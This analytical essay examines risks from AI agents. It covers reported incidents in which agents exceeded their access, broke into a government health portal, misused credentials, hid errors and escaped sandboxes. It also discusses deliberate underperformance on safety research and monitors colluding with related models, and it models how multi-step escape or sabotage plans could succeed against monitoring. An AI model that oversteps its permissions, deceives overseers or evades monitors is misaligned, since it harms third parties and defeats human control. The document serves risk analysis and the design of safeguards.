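*SNARE* (2026), another test of coding agents on harmless tasks, found unauthorised actions in 19.51% of runs. The similarity to 19.2% is probably a coincidence, because *SNARE*'s designers adapted their scenarios to draw out this behaviour. In one task, the user asked the agent only to move an old database to a new format, and all four agents shown exposed production credentials in the process.

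User complaints show that such failures also happen outside tests. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 7.5% of the reports concerned agents that went beyond the task, 4.2% agents that took a serious or hard-to-reverse step without asking, and 1.3% agents that bypassed or disabled a security control. Only 1.2% concerned agents that asked too often. These are shares of reported failures, so they don't measure how often agents fail, and people have more reason to report a deleted folder than an unnecessary question.

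METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and did something to deceive people or avoid detection. Such deception raises the fraction of incidents that go uncaught, so an organisation can't assume it will hear about every misuse of access.

### OpenAI's incidents and the Medicare portal

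In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Portal, an Australian government website, and accessed public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026) reports that the agent was doing a health research task at the time. That task sounds close to the first of the three settings, since research mostly involves reading. But the agent had internet access, so it could reach a system whose owner had never agreed to let it in. Although OpenAI could decide which tools its agent had, only the Australian government could authorise access to the non-public files.

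The public learned of the break-in in September. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, reports that Australian officials were angry at how long OpenAI took to tell them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays within the government too. Late discovery matters even if the agent did nothing more, because nobody can close the gap it used until they know about it.

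The portal was one of several cases that OpenAI made public that autumn. On September 16 the company released six reports, which Forlini (2026) describes in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* as the first under a new disclosure framework. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that the incidents involved unreleased models during training and evaluation. The models' misbehaviour included hiding errors, misusing credentials and moving files online.

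Four more reports followed in October, involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two of these incidents "critical", but discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened. By then the company had published 19 cases, most from May or June.

In a statement published in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said that misalignment had begun to cause new kinds of real-world impact that year. Its main example was an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident affected the security of OpenAI and others, and OpenAI disclosed it the day after starting to work with Hugging Face to understand what had happened.

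Nineteen published cases show that access can matter before a model is released. If a model can use credentials or reach the internet during training, its mistakes can already affect other people, and safeguards that a developer adds only at release come too late to prevent this. The cases don't show how often such mistakes happen, because there is no matching count of runs, and a company that searches harder will find more cases.

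### What narrow permissions prevent and what they cost

Limiting an agent's access works whether the agent misunderstood its task, was misled by an attacker, or is pursuing some aim of its own, because it can't leak a password it can't reach. In a February 2026 Anthropic test, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful request that looked like routine work. Claude sent the employee's credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. Since the request came from the user, the safeguards that examine a user's intentions had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the files and destinations the agent could reach would have stopped the leak.

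Many companies make this kind of protection impossible by giving an agent every permission that an employee in the same role might ever need. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) compares two ways of narrowing these permissions, using 600 written tasks for an imaginary company with six departments. The tasks called for up to 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Noyan gave each permission a weight of 1, 2 or 3 according to how dangerous it was, and an agent with all 15 had a total exposure of 31. The first method gives each department a fixed set of permissions. In the second, a small language model reads each task's description and predicts which permissions the task needs.

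| Limits applied, on 100 test tasks | Exposure removed | Tasks that lost a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| By department | 27.9% | 2% |
| By task | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both | 84.4% | 23% |

Limits by task removed three times as much exposure as limits by department, because most tasks use only a few of the permissions that a role includes. But more than a fifth of the tasks would then have failed or needed a person to step in. Noyan had decided in advance that a usable system should cause such problems in fewer than 10% of tasks and rarely grant unneeded permissions. None of the settings tested did both. The 84.4% also includes needed permissions that the system wrongly removed, so a system that refused everything would score 100%.

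Better predictions could reduce the number of blocked tasks, but they wouldn't reduce exposure much further. When permissions were limited by task, average exposure was still about 4.9 out of 31, and only about 0.5 of that came from permissions the task didn't need. Even a perfect permission system would have to grant the rest because the work required it. For example, an agent assigned to repair a production database needs access to that database.

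Finer permissions might help with some of the remainder. In Noyan's list, one permission covered reading any database, whether it held public prices or medical records. People who manage their own agents face a similar difficulty. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* describes an experiment in which people supervise an agent through a day of emails, travel and purchases. The designers included both necessary and excessive actions that spent money, sent information or deleted something. A rule against all spending would therefore have blocked purchases the user wanted, and a rule allowing all spending would have let through purchases they didn't want.

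Noyan's results come from written tasks, not from agents at work. An agent that lacks a permission may find another way to finish, ask for help or try to get around the restriction, and the test couldn't show which of these it would do. The model that sets the permissions relies on the task description, so someone who can tamper with the description can get the model to grant too much.

Isolating an agent can have less obvious drawbacks. Anthropic's Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the folders its user has chosen. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so the agent couldn't help fix the problem if the machine failed to start. The isolation also stopped customers' security software from monitoring the agent. Administrators can now export records of the agent's activity afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges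 that this isn't the same as live monitoring. In the risk formula, isolation lowers the access share but can raise the uncaught fraction.

People may also respond to tighter limits on an agent by checking it less and running it more. Anthropic says that an agent inside a firm boundary can run without approval for each step, and that a company can deploy an agent far more widely if the agent can only read a database than if it can change live systems. Both are sensible uses of a safer design, but they mean that the total risk may fall by much less than the risk of a single run.

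### When an agent can obtain more access

Everything so far assumes that an agent has only the permissions it was given. In practice, an agent that can read a repository containing a production password has the access of the third setting. An access share calculated from its official permissions is therefore too low, and the error is largest for agents that are good at finding and using credentials others have left exposed.

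Some agents already bypass their restrictions during ordinary work. Anthropic has seen Claude models break out of a restricted environment to complete a task. Its engineers expect more capable models to make fewer mistakes but to be better at finding workarounds that nobody thought to block. A restriction that worked for one model may therefore fail for the next, even if the company changes nothing else.

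An agent can also ask the user for permission, which may be a weak limit if users approve nearly every request. Automatic approval is more consistent. Anthropic's version blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands but stops only about 83% of the actions in which an agent goes beyond its task. Anthropic therefore recommends using it inside a restricted environment, not as a replacement for one.

Stix and colleagues expect both problems to get worse. They think economic and military competition will push people to grant broader access, and that future systems may persuade people to grant more or get around the restrictions themselves. Society would then reach what they call a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control if something went wrong. They argue that misalignment or a malfunction would probably trigger a loss of control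 eventually, and that society would have to keep preventing one indefinitely through monitoring, limits on what systems can do and emergency plans.

The conclusion depends on how the yearly chance of a disaster changes. If it stayed at 1%, the chance of at least one disaster within a century would be about 63%. If it started at 1% and better safeguards halved it each year, the total would stay below 2% indefinitely. Stix and colleagues don't estimate the yearly chance, so their argument is a reason to expect lasting pressure on permissions but doesn't establish that permissions must eventually fail.

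A company could test the limits it places on an agent by copying its systems into an isolated network, replacing the real credentials with fakes, and giving the agent a job that it can't finish with the permissions it has. The fake credentials the agent used would show how far its actual access extended. The company would have to repeat the test with each new model, because a new model might find passwords that the previous one couldn't.

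## How delegating more work leaves less of it checked

An agent with few permissions can still do a lot of harm if people rely on its work. Suppose a company lets an agent read the results of its safety experiments and write a weekly summary, which managers use to decide whether a model is ready for release. The agent can't change any data, but if it leaves out a bad result and nobody checks the original results, the company may release a dangerous model. Tighter permissions wouldn't prevent this, because the agent needs only to read the results and write the summary.

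Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gives two examples of how the danger of sabotage depends on how people use a model. The company would consider serious sabotage very unlikely if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people reviewed and reworked everything the models produced. It would consider such sabotage "highly plausible" if models routinely did major technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do. The models in the second example are also more capable, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of delegation.

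### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a company's staff can review 500 code changes a week. If its AI agents produce 1,000 changes a week, staff review half of them. If the agents produce 20,000, staff review 2.5% with the same effort. Suppose also that one change in 1,000 contains something the company wouldn't want, and that reviewers choose changes at random and recognise every bad one they read.

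| Invented example, per week | 1,000 changes | 20,000 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that people review | 500 (50%) | 500 (2.5%) |
| Unwanted changes | 1 | 20 |
| Unwanted changes that reviewers find | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unwanted changes that reviewers miss | 0.5 | 19.5 |

The number of bad changes that reviewers miss rises 39-fold. In the risk formula, the extra work contributes a factor of 20, and the uncaught fraction, which rises from 50% to 97.5%, contributes a factor of nearly two. Reviewers still find one bad change every two weeks, so a company that counts only the problems it finds would notice no difference. To keep reviewing half of all changes, the company would need 20 times as many reviewers.

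Real reviewers can do better than this by choosing the riskiest changes, but they also overlook some of the problems in what they read.

### How much work people have handed over

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's August risk report still described Claude's share as a "large majority", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but someone has to read the code whatever its value. The company calls human code review a new bottleneck.

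Anthropic's staff also use Claude for much more than product code. In April, Anthropic reported that its staff used Mythos Preview for research, model training, security and product safeguards, sometimes without frequent human involvement. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that from August to December 2025, the average number of times staff stepped in per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so they may have had less to correct.

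These figures describe one company, and other AI developers may delegate less or count differently. Ordinary firms seem to delegate much less. In DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%*, developers at more than 500 organisations estimated in early 2026 that AI generated about 30% of merged code on average. Estimates from memory are less reliable than Anthropic's count, but the gap is large.

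Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Claude took about ten actions per instruction on average, and sometimes more than 100. It took 12 per instruction for users who seemed expert in the task and about five for novices, so lack of expertise isn't the only reason people delegate.

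Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool) by its customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler, where approving every step is less practical. The true shares may be higher, because Anthropic can't see checks that customers make later in their own systems.

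Claude Code users who have run 750 sessions let it work without any manual approval in more than 40% of sessions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. When Claude Code asks for approval, users approve nearly every individual action but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. They may check plans more carefully, or plans may need changing more often. Since August 14, an automated check has replaced these requests by default in new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team subscriptions.

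Some agent-written code also reaches public software without a formal human review. In Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market*, only 44% of 268 agent-written pull requests merged into significant public repositories had a human reviewer. A person may still have looked at some of the others before merging them.

People can delegate more work without a new model. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth even when new models came out. Anthropic concluded that its existing models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them.

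### What follows when people check less

First, people discover unwanted actions later. In the example with 20,000 changes, people have a 1-in-40 chance of reading any particular bad change. If they don't read it, they will find it only if something breaks or someone searches old records. If agents keep repeating the same mistake, reviewers should find the first case after about two weeks at either volume, but by then the agents will have made it about 40 times at the higher volume instead of twice at the lower one.

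Anthropic has documented delays of this kind. Before the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests came to light, it generally had automated reviewers check only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests had finished. By spring 2026, it was also producing training environments, the practice tasks its models learn from, faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to decide on each one the systems flagged. During a freeze that began in April, it found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using. In both cases review didn't keep up with the volume of work, although Anthropic doesn't say how much of that volume came from delegation.

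The second consequence, that people lose the knowledge they need to judge the work, is supported mostly by reasoning, with little evidence. Someone who wrote a program knows why each part is there and may notice when a change makes no sense. After a year of approving an agent's changes, that person may know the program little better than a newcomer. Anthropic quotes one employee who hadn't written any code for about five months, and another who realises when everything breaks that "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." The company chose which remarks to publish, and these two don't measure anyone's skill.

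There is better evidence that knowledge helps people supervise an agent. After adjusting for the type and value of the work, Anthropic found that Claude Code sessions that ran into trouble still ended in a verified success 15% of the time when the user seemed to be an expert, compared with 4% for novices. This doesn't show that delegation erodes expertise. A company could test that by planting faults in code its engineers once knew well, then comparing how well the faults are found by engineers who had delegated for six months and by those who had kept writing code themselves.

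Third, stopping the system disrupts more work, so people act on warning signs more slowly. This too is mainly an argument, but there is some evidence of how much work would be lost. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. If the staff estimate were right, these teams would lose three quarters of their usual output in a week without AI, and they would also need time to take over work they hadn't done themselves.

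The more work a company would lose by pausing, the more evidence it needs before it stops. Suppose that ignoring a real problem would do as much harm as losing 100 days' work. If a pause loses one day's work, it is worthwhile once there is a 1% chance that the warning is real. If it loses ten days' work, the chance has to reach 10%. Investigators may need weeks to become that confident, and the agents keep working in the meantime. Even a careful company would face this delay. Competition adds to what a company loses by pausing. Anthropic writes that if one developer paused alone, the main effect would be to change which company was in front.

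Still, Anthropic did stop some work in 2026 despite considerable disruption. According to Anthropic, the April freeze blocked all changes to training environments for about a month. The company also paused its riskier training for several weeks after the July incidents became known. Earlier in the year, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new features. These measures suspended particular tests, training and products, but the company doesn't describe switching off the agents that write most of its code. It also admits that some flawed training environments stayed in use longer because reviewers mistook valid warnings for false alarms. It doesn't attribute that delay to the disruption that stopping would cause.

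A company could directly measure how much it depends on its agents by going without them for a day and recording which work stops and who can take it over.

### AI that reviews AI

The main counterargument is that AI can review every change and pass a small share to people. Suppose an automated reviewer catches 90% of the unwanted changes in the example and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. Out of 20,000 changes, it flags 18 of the 20 unwanted ones and about 400 harmless ones. People can read all of these, so the uncaught fraction falls from 97.5% to 10%, as long as they recognise the 18 real problems among the false alarms. If the reviewer wrongly flags 5% of harmless changes instead, it produces about 1,000 false alarms, so people can read only about half of the flags and find about nine of the 20 problems.

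At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer reads every proposed code change before it merges. The company tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Experienced engineers had written that code, so automated review should be compared with fallible people.

Other monitors check the records of agents' work afterwards. In April, Anthropic described one that checked all the replies written with extended reasoning in its most common agent software, for most staff. Another checked a quarter of the exchanges in which those agents used a tool to take an action. Further filters and automatic summaries picked out the most worrying cases, and researchers read about 50 records a week. The August report, as quoted by thezvi, gives the same number. If each of the roughly 30,000 agents then working at Anthropic had produced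 only one record a week, researchers would have read about one in 600.

That small share is less alarming because the researchers read the records that looked worst, so the check depends on how well the monitors choose them. Staff also check work outside this system, and Anthropic wrote in April that staff usually review what Mythos Preview produces. However, thezvi takes the August report to imply that people no longer do most of the company's internal code reviews. Anthropic's longer-term goal is to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI analyse them.

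An automated check can be much better than a person at routine approvals. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the automated check blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had less reason to be careful than someone protecting a real project, because the code wasn't theirs. Anthropic was also testing its own product.

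The same experiment suggests that a tired human adds little to an automated check. Testers refused only six of the commands that the check missed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Those six were 5% of the missed commands, whereas testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked. The numbers are small, but the commands that the check missed seem to have been harder for people to recognise too.

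Most of these reviewers are Claude models checking other Claude models. In April, Opus 4.6 monitored Mythos Preview, and by August Opus 4.8 had taken over one of the two monitors. Related models may share blind spots, just as copies of one model can fail together. If a reviewer catches 90% of ordinary faults, but a fifth of real faults are of a kind that neither model recognises, it catches only 72% overall. A test that planted only ordinary faults would still show a 90% catch rate. An older reviewer may lack some of a newer model's flaws, but it may have more trouble following the newer model's work.

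A reviewer could also deliberately cover for a related model. Anthropic considers this unlikely. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts that Claude models had scored, a substantial minority of them chosen at random or by other methods that didn't depend on the scores. They found few important misses and no sign of deliberate tampering. The company also ran small tests in which a misaligned monitor model might deliberately overlook another copy's bad behaviour. Nothing worrying happened, but a model had written the scenarios, which were probably not very realistic, and another Claude model graded most of the results.

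A model from another company would probably be more independent, but that company might have to handle confidential code. People can also read random records that no monitor has flagged. If they read 50 a week for a year and found no problem in any of the 2,600, the rule of three would put the rate of missed problems below about 1 in 870. That would rule out frequent failures of the monitors but not rare ones.

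### Which work people can safely hand over

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, recommends matching oversight of a task to how easily someone can verify the result, whether anyone can undo it, and how much damage a failure would do. A mathematical proof that a computer can check requires little trust in whoever produced it. Open-ended research is hard to verify, so it needs either a very trustworthy agent or expensive oversight. Irreversible actions, such as a financial trade or an email to a customer, call for stricter limits on the agent's authority.

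Sorting work in this way can make the shortage of review much less severe. In the tool calls that Anthropic studied, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. If the same were true of the 20,000 changes in the example, 160 would be irreversible, and people could read all of those and still have time for 340 others. Code changes may have a different rate than tool calls, though, and the result depends on correct sorting. If the agent decides which of its own changes are risky, a mistake can keep a dangerous change from reviewers.

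Tomašev and colleagues also borrow the idea of a span of control, the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. For AI, someone would have to establish how many agents a person can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. They expect the number to depend on the task and don't give a figure. They note that for the most critical work, monitoring an AI system may cost so much that a human worker is cheaper.

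Tomašev and colleagues define delegation as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and limits. These are hard to maintain when one agent passes work to a second, which passes it to a third. If each agent carries out any request that doesn't break an explicit rule, a small misunderstanding can pass down the chain unquestioned. They therefore want agents to challenge ambiguous requests or ask a person to confirm them. Claude Code already does some of this. Anthropic found that it asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though it may not be asking at the right moments.

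Safety research is among the hardest work to delegate on these terms. In an April 2026 experiment, Anthropic had a group of agents study how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. A score of 0% matched what the weak supervisor could achieve alone, and 100% matched what the strong model could achieve after training on correct answers. Two human researchers had reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 in computing. Anyone could verify that score, but people had to run another experiment to learn that the method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

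## Whether a model below the threshold can be the greater danger

Developers normally reserve their strongest safeguards for models above a capability threshold. That would be a mistake if a weaker model did more harm overall because many more copies of it were running, with broader permissions and fewer people checking their work. Whether this can happen depends on how much more damage the stronger model does when it goes wrong.

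### Two invented models

The hypothetical model from the risk formula example did 2,000,000 runs a year and caused 0.2 units of expected harm. Suppose that model is below the threshold, and its developer also has a stronger model above the threshold, which a few vetted customers run 2,000 times a year. The stronger model misbehaves just as often per run, and the same share of its misaligned actions have access to something important. But it is better at hiding what it does, so safeguards miss half of its harmful actions instead of a fifth, and each one they miss does 100 units of harm.

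| Invented example, per year | Below the threshold | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 2,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Seriously misaligned actions | 20 | 0.02 |
| Those with important access | 1 | 0.001 |
| Uncaught fraction | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Harm per event, in units | 1 | 100 |
| Expected harm, in units | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The weaker model does four times as much expected harm. It has 1,000 times as many runs, but the stronger model's harmful events go uncaught 2.5 times as often, so the weaker model causes 400 times as many uncaught harmful events. Each of the stronger model's events does 100 times as much damage, which reduces the ratio of expected harm to four. The stronger model would be the greater danger only if each of its events did more than 400 times as much damage.

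If both models delete databases, the stronger one is unlikely to do 400 times as much damage each time. But rare catastrophes can easily produce a 400-fold difference in average harm. Suppose the weaker model's uncaught actions do 1 unit of harm on average, while the stronger model's usually do 100 units but have a 3-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster of 1,000,000 units. The stronger model's average is then about 400 units. Which model is more dangerous therefore depends on how steeply harm rises with capability, and especially on rare outcomes that nobody can estimate well.

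Ryan Greenblatt roughly guesses that takeover risk is a hundred times higher for a model that can fully automate AI research than for one that makes it three times as fast. That increase already includes the effect of heavier use. By these figures, limiting the more capable model to a thousandth of its normal number of runs could make it less dangerous than the other. But that holds only if risk falls in proportion to the number of runs, which is doubtful for a model that needs just one good opportunity.

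A stronger model with few users may also have more access than a weaker one with many. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, an internal model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos. Withholding the model from the public does not keep it out of the company's own systems. In a report on an earlier model, Anthropic (2025) wrote that a model would probably have the most powerful affordances within Anthropic's own systems and those of major governments. If all of the stronger model's misaligned actions had important access, instead of 5%, its expected harm would be 1 unit a year, five times the weaker model's. The break-even point would fall from 400 units per event to 20.

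The gap in runs may not last either. Anthropic wrote that the unreliability of Claude Opus 4, its leading model in mid-2025, greatly limited how widely the company used it and what affordances it had. If people generally hold back unreliable models, the stronger model will usually get more runs and broader permissions. With 2,000,000 runs of its own, the stronger model in the table would do 50 units of expected harm, 250 times as much as the weaker one. The weaker model is most likely to be the greater danger when a high price or a restricted release limits how often the stronger one is run.

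### Plans that need every step to work

The argument so far assumes that each uncaught action does its harm immediately. A catastrophe may require much more than one such action. To escape its developer's control for good, a model would have to complete many steps in order, without a serious mistake and without anyone noticing in time. If weak models nearly always fail at this, running more of them would mostly produce more failed attempts.

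Anthropic relied on this point in its case for Opus 4, which often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. For example, it got two- and three-digit sums wrong and tried to receive payments at account numbers it had made up.

Suppose a harmful plan has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. The chance that it gets all 20 right is 0.8²⁰, or 1.15%, which is about one attempt in 87.

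Now suppose the model tries again after each failure, but each attempt has a 5% chance of detection. Detection stops all later attempts, though it can't undo one that has already succeeded. If *s* is the chance of success and *d* the chance of detection, then:

*chance of eventual success = s / (1 − (1 − s)(1 − d))*

With *s* at 1.15% and *d* at 5%, a model that makes one attempt after another without limit has about a 19% chance of succeeding before staff stop it.

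If 100 copies start the plan together, detecting one attempt comes too late to prevent the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *s*)¹⁰⁰, or about 69%. Staff would almost certainly detect at least one attempt, since the chance that all 100 go undetected is only 0.6%, but the harm may already have happened by then.

The results depend heavily on how reliable the model is at each step:

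| Success at each step | One attempt | Endless attempts in sequence | 100 attempts at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.004% | 0.07% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 0.08% | 1.6% | 7.7% |
| 80% | 1.15% | 19% | 69% |
| 90% | 12% | 73% | Over 99.9% |
| 95% | 36% | 92% | Over 99.9% |

At 60% reliability per step, it would take about 32,000 simultaneous attempts to match the chance of success that 100 attempts have at 80%. Running more copies can make up for a moderate lack of reliability but hardly for a severe one. The objection is therefore strong for models far below a threshold and weak for those just under it, where a single copy almost always fails but at least one of a hundred probably succeeds.

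The length of the plan matters just as much. With an 80% chance of success at each step, a plan with five steps instead of 20 would succeed 33% of the time, even with a single attempt. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR complained that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the complexity of some forms of sabotage. METR accepted that running agents secretly inside a company looks very complex, but wasn't sure how many steps it would take to undermine safety research or tamper with training data. It thought the models of 2025 might have been able to carry out such sabotage if a company took no precautions.

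### Where independence fails

These figures assume that the steps succeed or fail independently of one another, and that the attempts do too. But if one step needs a skill the model lacks, every copy will fail at that step, and 100 copies will do no better than one. If nobody knows whether the model has the skill, the 1.15% might be the chance that the plan works for this model at all. The chance that any copy succeeds would then stay at 1.15% however many copies try.

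Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the model. If an early attempt leaves something useful behind, such as an account that still works, later ones don't have to start from the beginning. If the first ten steps are already done, the model completes the remaining ten in 10.7% of attempts, about nine times as often as it completes all 20.

Copies can also help within a single attempt. If the model can recognise a failed step and retry it once without penalty, its success rate per step rises from 80% to 96%, and the whole plan then succeeds 44% of the time. Repeating steps achieves far more with the same effort than repeating whole plans. METR similarly thought that very expensive software around Opus 4, such as a system that took a vote among 1,000 answers, might make it reliable at many programming tasks that need an hour of independent work. But METR didn't consider this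 strong evidence of danger, because such a setup would be impractical and hour-long tasks were still far below what serious sabotage would need.

Detection may not be independent either. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the monitors cannot detect this kind of plan, and that otherwise each attempt has a 10% chance of detection. The average chance of detection per attempt is still 5%, but an endless sequence of attempts now succeeds about 55% of the time, because in half of the cases the attempts can continue until one succeeds.

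The 69% for simultaneous attempts is probably too high, because if the plan takes days and monitors work continuously, staff could notice one copy early and stop the rest halfway. The figure also assumes that all 100 copies attempt the same plan, which requires either a shared goal or a common trigger. Anthropic's experiments with teams of agents suggest that having the same weights isn't enough to make copies cooperate.

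### Harms that add up and harms that need one success

Whether volume or ability matters more depends on the kind of harm. Ten incidents such as deleted files, leaked passwords or broken releases do roughly ten times as much damage as one, and a weak model with the right permissions can cause them. For such harms, the comparison of the two invented models works fairly well, and a model below the threshold can easily do more damage than one above it.

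Other harms happen only if an attempt succeeds completely. If a company's models try to escape 99 times and fail each time, the company has 99 incidents to investigate but still controls all its models. For these harms, the table of 20-step plans is the better guide.

Anthropic made a similar distinction for Opus 4. Its evidence gave strong reassurance about harm that would require long, reliable and unnoticed work, but less about harm from one-off actions. Anthropic was least able to rule out that the model would leak company secrets to damage the company, which was also the furthest from direct catastrophe of the possibilities it considered. On this evidence, Opus 4 could more easily have caused the lesser harms than the greatest ones.

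Some harms that add up could still contribute to a catastrophe. One route Anthropic examines is a model doing slightly worse work than it could across many pieces of safety research. No single lapse has to do much damage, so the model needs no long plan, and the total damage grows with the amount of research people delegate to it. Random lapses partly cancel out over many experiments, but a bias that all copies share remains however many experiments the company averages.

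thezvi expects deliberate underperformance to come to light over time but thinks poor work from a lack of motivation might not. The blogger believes that some of this already happens, probably with too small an effect to be a serious problem yet. METR's reviewers named another route that needs few steps. They thought Anthropic had concentrated on whether a model could spoil particular experiments and paid too little attention to whether it could steer a team towards less useful ones.

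### The claim that a model would give itself away

Anthropic argued in August 2026 that repeated attempts would expose a harmful model. In the sequential model, this corresponds to the 81% of cases in which detection comes before success. The argument works only while detection is much more likely than success on each attempt. With a 95% success rate per step, a single attempt succeeds more than a third of the time, and a model that needs only one or two attempts leaves little for monitors to find. The argument therefore applies best to a company's weaker models.

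Anthropic's tests of Opus 4 suggest that its chance of being detected would have been well above 5%. In one test, Opus 4 had to do an ordinary task and a secret harmful one without a monitor noticing. With extended reasoning turned on, it couldn't avoid mentioning the secret task. Another test required the balance described in the sequential model, which meant misbehaving rarely enough to avoid spot checks but often enough to succeed at least once. Anthropic found that Opus 4 did extremely poorly in the conditions most like real monitoring. If each attempt had a 50% chance of being detected, the 20-step plan would succeed only 2.3% of the time, even with unlimited attempts.

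The August claim is also limited to reversible harm from Anthropic's own use of its models, and it leaves out the gradual underperformance described above. Anthropic addresses irreversible harm, such as a model escaping to outside computers, in a separate argument. thezvi rejects that argument too, and is not convinced that the company can reliably stop future models from copying themselves out. thezvi also sees no reason to presume that an escape by Model 2 would be harmless.

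The main reply to the claim about reversible harm comes from thezvi, who says Anthropic overlooked the break-ins in its own tests until it had a reason to look. Anthropic later searched old transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, which is good evidence that the company can find such attempts in its records. But it has to find them soon. If agents make 30 more attempts at the 20-step plan between the first detected attempt and the moment someone acts on it, the chance of success rises from 19% to 43%.

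### Whether thresholds already assume the worst

A defender of capability thresholds can answer that developers already account for a bad deployment by testing models with generous access to tools and trying hard to bring out their abilities. If a model still can't complete a harmful task, customers with fewer tools and less expertise shouldn't be able to make it do so either.

This answer is good where a model's lack of skill is what prevents the harm. It is weaker where almost any capable model could do the damage, because testing whether an agent can delete a database would only confirm that it can. Giving a model generous access in a test also doesn't reproduce the effect of thousands of simultaneous attempts, or of a company that has stopped checking the model's work.

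The testing may also be less demanding than the defence assumes. Anthropic wrote that it was not highly confident it had brought out Opus 4's full ability in any of its three sabotage tests, and that better prompts might noticeably improve the results. A developer can leave a margin for such errors, but the table of 20-step plans shows that it might have to be large. If testers measure 70% reliability per step and users later get 80%, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds rises from 8% to 69%. Anthropic's August report also lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

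Anthropic's case for Opus 4 also contains evidence that being below a threshold was not enough reassurance. The company relied on the model's limited abilities, its lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and the monitoring and security that limited its affordances. It warned that substantially weakening any one of these could substantially increase the risk. Monitoring and security are part of the deployment, so they could change even if the model stayed the same.

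### Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6

Anthropic had determined that Opus 4 did not cross its threshold for AI research, so its policy didn't depend on the sabotage report. The company wrote the report as a pilot for later models that would cross the threshold. It found a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk that Opus 4's own misaligned actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's staff could not agree on a precise probability.

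METR agreed that the risk was very low but had reservations about Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't hide dangerous motives without working out how in its written reasoning, where monitors would see it. METR thought a model might learn to hide them more instinctively, especially if training had discouraged it from writing such thoughts down. Anthropic first told METR that this training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR still considered this kind of hidden misalignment unlikely in a model with such limited abilities.

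Anthropic also judged Opus 4.6 to be below the AI research threshold but described such judgments as "difficult and subjective". To avoid relying on them, it had promised that every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5 would get a sabotage report written to the standard for models above the threshold. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 again rated the risk as very low but not negligible, although the company's staff were by then using the model heavily for coding, data generation and other agent work. This fits thezvi's expectation that the leading companies will act on an obviously risky model even if it is technically below a threshold.

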